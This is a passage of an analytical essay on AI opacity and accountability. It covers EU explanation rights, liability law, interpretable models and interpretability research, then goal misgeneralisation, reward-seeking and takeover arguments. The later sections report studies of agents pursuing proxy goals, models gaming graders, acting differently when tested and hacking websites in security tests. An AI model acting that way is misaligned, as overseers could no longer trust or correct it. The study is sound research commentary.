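
European law gives people a similar right for automated decisions in general. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the information it did give her showed that her credit standing was very good.

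In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. A firm can't satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The bank would fail this test if it gave a rejected applicant the 250-page book of its network's weights. A firm that believes the information contains a trade secret must tell an authority or court, which then balances the interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

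The judges suggested that a firm might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Even a bank that understands none of its network's weights could work this out by rerunning the network with one fact changed at a time. Suppose the network puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 58% and the bank requires at least 60%. Staff might find that she would have passed with £2,000 less debt, one more year at her address, or a different postcode. All three findings would be true, and the bank would choose which to put in its letter.

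In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen object to laws that rely on explanations of this kind. They argue that explanations produced after the fact for an opaque model are not unique and often don't give the actual reasons for a decision. They would rather lawmakers chose openly between a readable model and a more accurate one. Their objection matters most when an applicant suspects discrimination, since the bank could truthfully cite the £2,000 and leave out the postcode. It matters less to an applicant who only wants to know what to change before she applies again, although Babic and Cohen doubt that such explanations are reliable even for that. A duty to explain may therefore do less to keep inscrutable models out of use than the CFPB's wording implied.

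### What a careful maker could have foreseen

When an AI system injures someone, the legal dispute is usually about compensation. Under fault-based liability, chiefly negligence, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a harm that a careful person would have foreseen. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show carelessness. For a product, the victim generally needs to prove only that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

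The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Imagine an insulin pump in which a learned model sets the doses. Each year it gives one patient in 1,000 a dangerous dose, which causes £1,000,000 of harm. A separate device that caps the dose would prevent this, at a yearly cost of £200 per patient. The expected loss, P × L, is £1,000 per patient, so the maker should fit the cap.

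Now suppose that the maker's tests found no dangerous doses, and that it reasonably estimated the risk at one in 100,000. P × L is then only £10, and leaving out a £200 precaution looks sensible. If the court accepts the estimate, an injured patient gets nothing. Under strict liability, the maker would pay an average of £1,000 per patient each year whatever it had believed, so it would have a reason to find out the true risk. A fault rule rewards makers for reasonable ignorance of a danger, and an inscrutable model makes ignorance easier to defend. A court could still decide that it was careless to sell a pump that nobody understood, which would fit Kroll's idea of malpractice, but the patient would have to prove the carelessness.

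California has ruled out one form of the excuse. Since 1 January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present other evidence about causation and foreseeability. The maker of the pump could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is the excuse that Campolo and Crawford described.

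The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes further by imposing strict liability and making defects easier to prove. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts must presume the defect, the link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and says that claimants need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. Courts must also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence as required.

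The maker can rebut these presumptions, but doing so is harder if it can't explain its own model. If the patient shows that the pump probably gave the wrong dose, and the court presumes a defect, the maker has to prove that the model was not defective. Under a negligence rule, not being able to explain the model might have protected the maker from liability.

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date, so no court has yet used these presumptions to decide a case. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a refused loan or a lost job. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but it abandoned that proposal in 2025.

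Makers also keep one defence based on ignorance. Unless national law excludes it, they can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company might quote safety researchers who say that nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights. That would not be enough if testing could have revealed the defect. The Court of Justice held in 1997 that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the usual practice of the industry.

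A US discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the news site Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under such a rule, a developer could not avoid liability by saying it did not intend the model's actions. The draft is not law, and it had only one Republican backer in early December 2026.

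### How often the excuse has worked

In the four cases, nobody seriously argued that a system was beyond anyone's understanding. The companies in the Wisconsin, Texas and Austrian cases knew their own formulas but kept them secret, and Air Canada did not explain its chatbot. Looser versions of the excuse, based on secrecy or on blaming the machine, succeeded in only one of the four cases, *Loomis*, where the court allowed the secret score partly because it had made no difference to the sentence.

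Four famous cases are a poor sample, because people who never learn that they lost a job over a score don't sue, and many disputes end in settlements, as Houston's did. Babic and Cohen quote another law review article on a "growing body of case law" in which courts have struck down algorithmic decisions for lack of fair procedure. That suggests the Houston ruling was not a fluke, but the fair procedure requirement applies to public bodies. Someone injured by a private company's model has to rely on liability rules, under which ignorance can still help a defendant who was not at fault.

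Opacity also delays people, even when they win in court. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK the information she was entitled to. The firm gave her nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and she had to sue again. The Court of Justice confirmed her right to an explanation in February 2025, more than five years after she was refused a €10 phone contract.

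## Is inscrutability a choice?

A company that says nobody can explain its model may be telling the truth and still be at fault, if it could have used a model that people can explain. Kroll's argument depends on this usually being the case. He blames opacity on power, and when even a system's owners don't understand it, he replies that they chose the opacity when they chose the method. Whether that is fair depends on what else they could have built, and the alternatives for analyzing a table of loan records are very different from the alternatives to a language model.

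### Four lines against 130 factors

The best evidence for Kroll's position comes from Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she called it a myth that accurate models must be hard to understand. Her claim mainly concerns tables whose columns are facts that people chose and can name, such as age or missed payments. She wrote that on carefully prepared data of this kind, neural networks often do no better than simple models.

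Her main example is a rival to COMPAS, the secret score in the Florida audit and the Wisconsin case. It predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, and this is the whole model:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
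4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Nobody wrote these rules by hand. A learning program called CORELS found them in the Florida records by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.005, a rule has to remove at least half a percentage point of errors to earn its place. Suppose three rules get 33.5% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. A fourth rule that cut the errors to 33.2% would bring the total to 0.332 + 0.020 = 0.352, so the program would leave it out.

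*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares such lists with COMPAS on ten held-back portions of the records. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Both figures varied by about two points from one portion to another, so the half-point gap is too small to show that either is more accurate. The lists reach this accuracy using only age, sex and earlier offences, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

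According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that it is simple enough for people to understand if the company published it. So COMPAS was opaque because of a business decision, as Kroll would expect.

Anyone can also see that the short list counts sex only for people aged 18 to 20, whereas Loomis and the state of Wisconsin couldn't agree on how COMPAS had used his. A short list also leaves less room for typing errors, which Rudin says have sometimes changed bail decisions when made in COMPAS forms. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

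The list has much the same racial gap that ProPublica found in COMPAS. Matching COMPAS's accuracy is also a modest achievement, since both were wrong about a third of the time. But critics can see from the list what to argue about, such as whether a record of earlier offences reflects where the police patrol as well as what people did.

Credit scoring gives a better test. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models predicted defaults in this data as well as the black boxes did. Her own team won a prize with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each group of facts. In an earlier project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods her team tried performed within 1% of one another. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors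 in the data that they could fix.

Readable models have sometimes been less accurate than opaque ones. In the 1990s pneumonia project, for example, logistic regression was less accurate than the neural network. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that matched the opaque methods they tried on pneumonia records, but developing it had taken a lot of research. Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do so.

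A vast number of different models fit the same data about equally well, a fact that caused trouble for Kroll earlier. Rudin uses it to explain why accurate, readable models so often exist. She calls the good models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read. She presents this as a likely reason, not a proof, and it doesn't help find the readable model.

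Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate readable models were on the same task. Kroll makes a similar comparison with environmental law, which requires firms to control harmful processes with the best available technology. Under either rule, the bank would have to show that it had looked for a simpler model without success, rather than just say that its network of 12,301 weights was hard to explain.

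### Making a language model readable

Language models don't start from a table of named facts, so Rudin's evidence doesn't apply to them. She also extended the argument to photographs. Her colleagues built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, and these were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A viewer can see that the network matched one sparrow's throat with another's, but not how it measures their similarity.

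Researchers have recently tried two main ways of training language models to be readable. One makes the weights themselves easier to read. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one idea across many units.

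The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they removed as many units as they could while the model still performed well, and called the remainder a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

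One circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. A plain list needs one, and a list of lists needs two. The model flags every opening bracket, averages the flags over the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. If one in ten pieces of text is an opening bracket, the average is 0.1 and the model writes one closing bracket. If two in ten are, the average is 0.2 and it writes two. But a long list of lists might have only two opening brackets in 40 pieces, which lowers the average to 0.05, so the model writes one closing bracket when it should write two. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Long lists also caused the mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

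This understanding is much better than what test scores give, since it let the researchers predict a failure before they had seen it. They achieved it for three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. The parts that handle quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine, so even there the researchers explained only what the parts do for that task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and finds that a substantial share of the surviving weights make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models like the bank's network.

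Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and they have not found a way to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex things in ways that no simple description can capture.

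The other approach leaves most of the network alone and makes its last step readable. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a library of over 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects to tone, and used a program to label the training text with them. Human raters scored how well the concept names fitted their associated words, giving them an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

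Just before the model picks a word, a concept step splits its internal state into concepts from the library, further concepts that the model found for itself and that have no names, and a remainder. The score of every possible word is an exact sum of the three:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose the word "mortgage" scores 8, with 5 from a concept named "home finance", 2 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. Then 87.5% of the score comes through concepts, but only 62.5% comes through a named one. In Steerling-8B, the share that comes through concepts, including unnamed ones, averages 87.6% over many predictions.

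Madsen and colleagues considered dropping the remainder so that everything would go through concepts, but this weakened the model too much in a test. They explicitly do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers before the concept step are an ordinary opaque network, so a reader can learn that "home finance" raised the score of "mortgage" without learning how the network identified home finance as the subject.

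A concept's name may also leave something out. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a component that predicts a concept may carry other information. In a lending model, a component labelled "steady job" could also encode the applicant's sex, and someone who trusted the label would miss it. Madsen and colleagues train their model to reduce this leakage, but they don't claim to have eliminated it.

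The concept step seems to carry a far smaller penalty than sparse weights. Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of compute, and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The full model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the concept step. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a harder set of tests, where two of its five rivals scored about 55%.

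Other work on concepts is mixed. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes adding a concept step to an existing language model without loss of performance. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the strictest designs, which pass everything through a fixed list of concepts, often lose accuracy because the list leaves out information the task needs. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should treat the use of concepts as a design decision as basic as how a model divides up text or stores what it has read.

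So language-model developers do choose how readable to make their models, and most choose not to put much effort into it. But for now they can't build a model that is both as capable as the leading ones and readable throughout. The sparse models are very weak and readable only in places, and Steerling-8B is more capable but readable mainly at its last step.

### What aircraft have that language models lack

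Kroll offers aviation as a counterexample to the excuse of complexity. He says its engineers first state the properties they must guarantee, for example that moving a cockpit control always moves the matching surface on the wing or tail. They then derive requirements from these properties, such as fitting several actuators (the devices that push the surface) so that one can fail safely.

Engineers calculate guarantees of this kind from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an actuator fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If two of them fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, so with these invented failure rates two actuators would meet that standard. The calculation requires a written property to protect, a measured failure rate for each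 part, and good reason to think the parts don't fail together. For the most critical software, engineers must also keep tracing records like NASA's and run tests that exercise every decision in the code.

A language model fits this scheme badly. Its makers can specify that it should be honest and helpful, but no instrument can check that the way a sensor checks the angle of a wing flap. An aircraft also has stated limits on speed, height and weight, while a chatbot accepts any text.

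A neural network's components are better understood than an aircraft's actuator in one respect, because every unit does an exact sum and never wears out. But an engineer can say what the aircraft loses if an actuator jams, whereas nobody can say what most of the units in a large model do. That makes the usual software tests easy to pass and nearly useless. Running a few hundred applications through the bank's network would probably switch every unit on and off at least once, but it would leave untested almost all the combinations of units that other applicants could produce.

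Redundancy also fails, because two copies of the same model make the same mistake on the same input, and two different models trained on much the same text may well share mistakes.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would react faster than they did. Investigators could identify both errors because people had written the software's rules and recorded the assumptions. If a large language model caused a similar failure, investigators might not find a written rule that explained it.

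Engineers can still borrow part of the aviation approach by putting limits around a model instead of inside it. An insulin pump with a separate device that caps the dose can't deliver an overdose, whatever its learned model does, as long as the cap works. A chatbot with no access to a bank's payment system can't make a payment. These guarantees cover only harms that someone can describe in advance and block from outside. For example, blocking payments doesn't prevent the chatbot from giving bad advice.

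Aviation supports Kroll's claim that complexity alone doesn't make a system ungovernable, but not the further claim that developers could give today's language models similar guarantees if they wanted to. Aircraft have such guarantees because people designed their parts to do particular jobs, and developers don't design a model's parts that way when they train it.

### Three choices

Kroll could rightly answer that nobody forced the developers to skip it, but "inscrutability is a choice" can refer to three decisions: which model to train, whether to train one at all, and whether to deploy it.

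Rudin writes about the decision of which model to train. If a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, an organisation that trains the opaque one gives up understanding and gains nothing except perhaps a trade secret. If no readable model performs as well, the organisation has to choose between understanding and performance, and reasonable people may prefer performance. For example, a hospital might accept an opaque model that catches more cancers. Rudin's rule would allow this, because it bans black boxes only where a readable model performs equally well.

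Even then, the other two decisions remain, namely whether to train a language model and whether to put it to a given use. Different people usually make them. A company that rents a chatbot had no say in how its developer trained it, but can still decide what to use it for. For example, it can let the chatbot draft letters but keep it out of loan decisions.

That decision also makes Rudin's argument relevant again. A bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to decide loans can't defend itself by saying that no readable language model is as capable, because it could have used the points score instead. For many of the decisions that worried Pasquale and ProPublica, a readable alternative exists for the task even though none exists for the chatbot.

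For tasks that only a large language model can do, inscrutability is a choice only in the sense that having the system is a choice. That choice makes its owners answerable, since people who knowingly build something they can't understand are responsible for building it. But it doesn't show that anyone understands the system, and Kroll overreaches when he calls the barrier illusory, because a barrier that people chose to create can still be real.

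Developers often reply that competition leaves them no choice. They have a point about the cost. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, observed that explanations take labour and computing, that customers commonly pay for the computing they use, and that they tend to prefer a cheaper or stronger model to one that is easier to explain. If an ordinary model cost £1 million to train, a sparse model of equal ability would cost between £100 million and £1 billion, and each answer would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. If only one company switched to sparse models, it would soon lose its customers.

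Using an opaque model is still a choice when the alternative is expensive, and a rule that applies to every competitor can reduce that expense. Lenders compete mostly within one country, so if its regulator adopted Rudin's rule for credit scoring, they wouldn't lose much business to rivals with opaque models. Such a rule would work less well for language models, because companies sell them across borders and one country's rule doesn't bind developers elsewhere. A language model developer may sincerely believe that a rival will build the model anyway. But the developer is still making a decision, and outsiders can examine its reasons as Kroll wants, by asking what the company expected to lose by waiting and whether it ever tried to train a more readable model.

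## Why do safety researchers say that learned goals cannot be read?

A developer could answer all of those questions honestly and still not know what its model is trying to do. Safety researchers accept that the developer knows which text the model learned from, how training adjusts the weights, and what earned a reward. They claim that these facts don't establish what the trained system pursues, and that nobody can yet reliably find out by examining the weights. The weights determine how the model responds in any situation, so they contain the information, but in a form that people can't read.

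The claim that learned goals cannot be read is different from the claim that nobody can follow a system's calculations. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined millions of positions a second, too many for anyone to follow. People still knew that its aim was to win, because its programmers had given it that aim. Nobody writes an aim into a trained system in this way.

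### Purpose and goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its makers optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose because somebody designed it to keep water in, but it has no goal because it doesn't consider options and choose among them.

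Safety researchers say a system optimises only if it searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well by some standard represented inside it. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on its internal structure, and good behaviour alone can't prove that it has one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

When training produces a system that does search, two searches are going on. Training looks for weights, and the system looks for actions:

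weights = the setting whose behaviour earns the most reward

behaviour = the actions that best serve the goal inside those weights

Training rewards behaviour, so it shapes the learned goal only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose learned goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, so the robot cleans well and earns a high reward. In a house with a potted plant, it might vacuum up the soil, even if the reward measured cleanliness perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the goal match the reward "inner alignment", and the task of making the reward match what people want "outer alignment".

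### The coin at the end of the level

Hubinger and colleagues offered arguments but no experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment using CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to train an agent, a program that chooses actions. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level.

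The trained agent played these levels well. Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skill but used it for something other than what earned the points. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the ordinary failure in which an agent can't cope with a new situation at all.

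The records of the training could not have warned anyone. Let R be the reward that the researchers used, 10 points for the coin, and let R′ be a rival they never wrote down, 10 points for reaching the end. For every route h that the agent took in training,

R(h) = R′(h)

because the coin and the end were in the same place. Training uses the reward only through these numbers. Suppose the researchers had repeated the whole process with the same starting weights, the same levels and the same random choices, but with R′ in the code. Every reward would have been the same, so every adjustment would have been the same, and the final weights would have matched to the last digit. Asking whether the feedback taught the agent to get the coin or to reach the end has no answer, since it taught both equally. This is the underdetermination argument. Two goals that agree in every training situation receive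 identical feedback, so nothing in that feedback can tell them apart.

When several goals fit the training reward equally well, the one a network learns depends on which kinds of pattern its learning method picks up most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a stand-in for the reward when it is simpler than the real thing or turns up more often. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the reward had never favoured colour over shape.

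There can be more than two candidates. "Go to the end wall" and "keep moving right" also look the same in training, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through:

| Level | An agent that pursues the coin | An agent that pursues the end wall | An agent that keeps moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: coin beside the end wall | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin |
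| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall |
| Coin somewhere else, and a wall it can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Passes through the wall |

The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, so "keep moving right" best fits its behavior. But the training method also produces a second component, which estimates how many points are still to come and guides the learning of the component that acts. The second component's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The two components of this small system had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

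### Would more varied training settle it?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere. It is hard to see why such small changes would work if wrong goals were inevitable.

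Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. They then varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Both remedies also depended on somebody suspecting the right confusion. The researchers varied the coin's position because they already had "reach the end" in mind. The bank would have to think of clothing before it could test whether clothing affected its video interviews. Nobody can list in advance all the confusions possible for a chatbot that talks about everything.

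*CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that needs less help. Its agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent went for the coin, and since the rewards could not show which goal was right, that choice must have come from assumptions in the method. The method also required the agent to see levels in which the coin and the end were in different places.

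*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) studies an extreme case of the problem in an economic model. A trainer corrects an agent in some situations, which changes the agent's preferences, and the agent then acts on the new preferences everywhere else. If the trainer knows roughly what form the preferences can take, correcting the agent in a few situations improves its behaviour in others. If the preferences could take any form, training helps only in the situations it covered.

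Real networks fall somewhere in between, because they do generalise in fairly regular ways. To look for these regularities, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 100 training sequences and observed the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the environment help determine what an agent goes on to pursue. If researchers find enough such regularities, developers may one day predict a system's goal from experience with similar systems, much as a doctor predicts the course of an illness without tracing every cell. They can't yet do this dependably for large language models.

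### Traits that nobody rewarded

An agent can learn to pursue a stand-in for the reward even if the two don't match perfectly. In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, an agent earned points by opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had earned no points by itself, but in training it had gone along with earning them.

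*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology to describe how this works. George Price devised it in 1970 to calculate how natural selection changes the average of some trait. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions in training, and only correct answers earn a reward. It sounds confident in 50 answers, of which 30 are correct, and hesitant in the other 50, of which 20 are correct. If training simply replaced the batch with copies of the 50 rewarded answers, 30 of every 50 answers would now sound confident. The share has risen from 50% to 60%, although the reward took no account of tone. In its simplest form the Price equation gives the same result:

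change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward = (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.10

The covariance measures how much the trait and the reward vary together. Real training takes far smaller steps, but many more of them. One experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking* used a policy simple enough to write out as a table, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The trait played no part in the reward, but it became more common when it accompanied good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones.

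In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. They checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The method predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

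Counting shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training exercises. If they are spread over 10 kinds of task, a trick that suits one kind can be rewarded in up to 1,000 exercises, but if they are spread over 1,000 kinds, that number falls to 10. The habit of working out what the grader will score highly can be rewarded in all 10,000 exercises either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, adds that reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

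So varied training, which fixed the agent in CoinRun, may not fix a language model. Moving the coin broke the link between the coin and the end of the level, but no amount of variety breaks the link between a task and its reward. The goals "do the task well" and "do whatever the grader will score highly" earn the same reward when the grader marks correctly, and the second earns more when the grader makes mistakes.

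Reward-seeking is a prediction about what training favours, and the evidence that it happens in practice is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI reported signs of it in one of OpenAI's models in July 2026, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated their test on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several related motives that training would favour about equally, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

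### How sure the researchers are

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that current systems certainly did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, that nobody knew whether future ones would, and that the problem might turn out to be easy. Their reason to expect trouble was that if many goals fit the training equally well and only one is intended, most systems that do well in training will have some other goal. This assumes that every goal is equally likely, but learning methods favour some goals over others. Hubinger and colleagues answered that among so many wrong goals, some will probably be simpler than the right one. That is plausible, though language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people want, so a roughly right goal may be simple for them too.

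In April 2025, Amodei repeated his colleague Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", much as a gardener chooses the plant, the soil and the trellis but can't predict the exact shape that grows. He argued that because developers can't see the mechanism, they can't meaningfully predict whether a model will act against their intentions. Asking the model doesn't settle the question either, and he compared it to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

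He also conceded that he knew of no solid evidence at that time that models deceived people or sought power in real use. He said he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them "laughably unconvincing". He bet strongly that researchers would have a reliable way of diagnosing models from the inside within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI would come sooner.

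Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that their models hacked outside websites during internal security testing, but this has not ended the argument. The newsletter writer Sam (2026) points out in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that people read these admissions as a sign of models slipping out of control, as evidence of careless network security, or as publicity stunts.

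Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, are far more certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that AIs will have "weird, strange, alien preferences" and pursue them until humanity is extinct. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares summed up the reasoning as "You don't get what you train for" and compared AI to human appetite. A taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat well, but after people invented fast food, the small gap between what they enjoyed and what was good for them became a large one.

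Hubinger and colleagues had used evolution in a similar way, noting that people don't care much about spreading their genes and often choose to have no children. But they did not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. One weakness is that evolution can't notice a mistake and plan a correction, whereas Langosco and colleagues could place the coin at random in a few training levels once they saw what their agent was doing. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that researchers could not repeat the experiment with a system powerful enough to resist.

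The underdetermination argument supports Hubinger and colleagues' claim that a system's goal can differ from the reward, and Amodei's claim that developers can't rule this out. To support their forecast, Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that the differences will be large, that the system will be able to act on them, and that nobody will catch and fix the problem first. A review in Lawfare similarly objects that their book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what would happen before anyone built a superhuman one. One can reject the book's forecast and still accept that nobody can read a model's goal.

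### What Kroll's evidence leaves out

Kroll thought people could understand a system through its design, which he called intensional understanding, and through its measured results, which he called extensional understanding. Design records show what Hubinger and colleagues call the purpose. The records for the CoinRun agent would have satisfied a strict reviewer. The requirement was to collect the coin, the code rewarded only that, and the test log showed the agent collecting the coin in level after level. A table like NASA's could have linked all three correctly, and the reviewer would still have been wrong about what the agent pursued.

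Measured results show more than design records because they concern what the system does, but they cover only the situations that somebody measured. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats behavioural tests as measuring instruments. Such tests can detect violations and show how robust a system is within a fixed set of tests, but they can't guarantee that only one underlying objective explains the good results. The results can also mislead if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

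Developers also cannot safely test how a system behaves when it could actually succeed in going rogue, which is what they most want to know. Carlsmith (2025) calls these cases "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. If developers put a system in such a case and it behaved badly, the harm would be real. They therefore have to judge from safe situations, where a system that follows instructions behaves the same as one that follows them only until it has something to gain by not doing so.

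*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also cites Agarwal's results on the mathematical limits of checking whether a system has some alignment property for every possible input. For networks like the bank's, the problem is NP-hard, which means that every known general method can need an amount of computing that grows very rapidly with the size of the network. For systems that can run any program, no method always works, much as in Rice's theorem. Kroll's response to Rice's theorem was that designers can write a program so that it is easy to check. That still works for a property someone can state and build in, such as a maximum dose of insulin, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. But nobody knows how to state "pursues what its makers intended" in a form that an engineer could build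 in.

The problem is more serious for agents that take many steps on their own, choose how to carry out a task and meet situations that nobody foresaw. The bank's network only takes in 20 facts, gives out one number and stops. It has a purpose but almost certainly no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, so for lending decisions Kroll's evidence misses hidden rules rather than a hidden goal.

### Who is responsible for a goal nobody chose?

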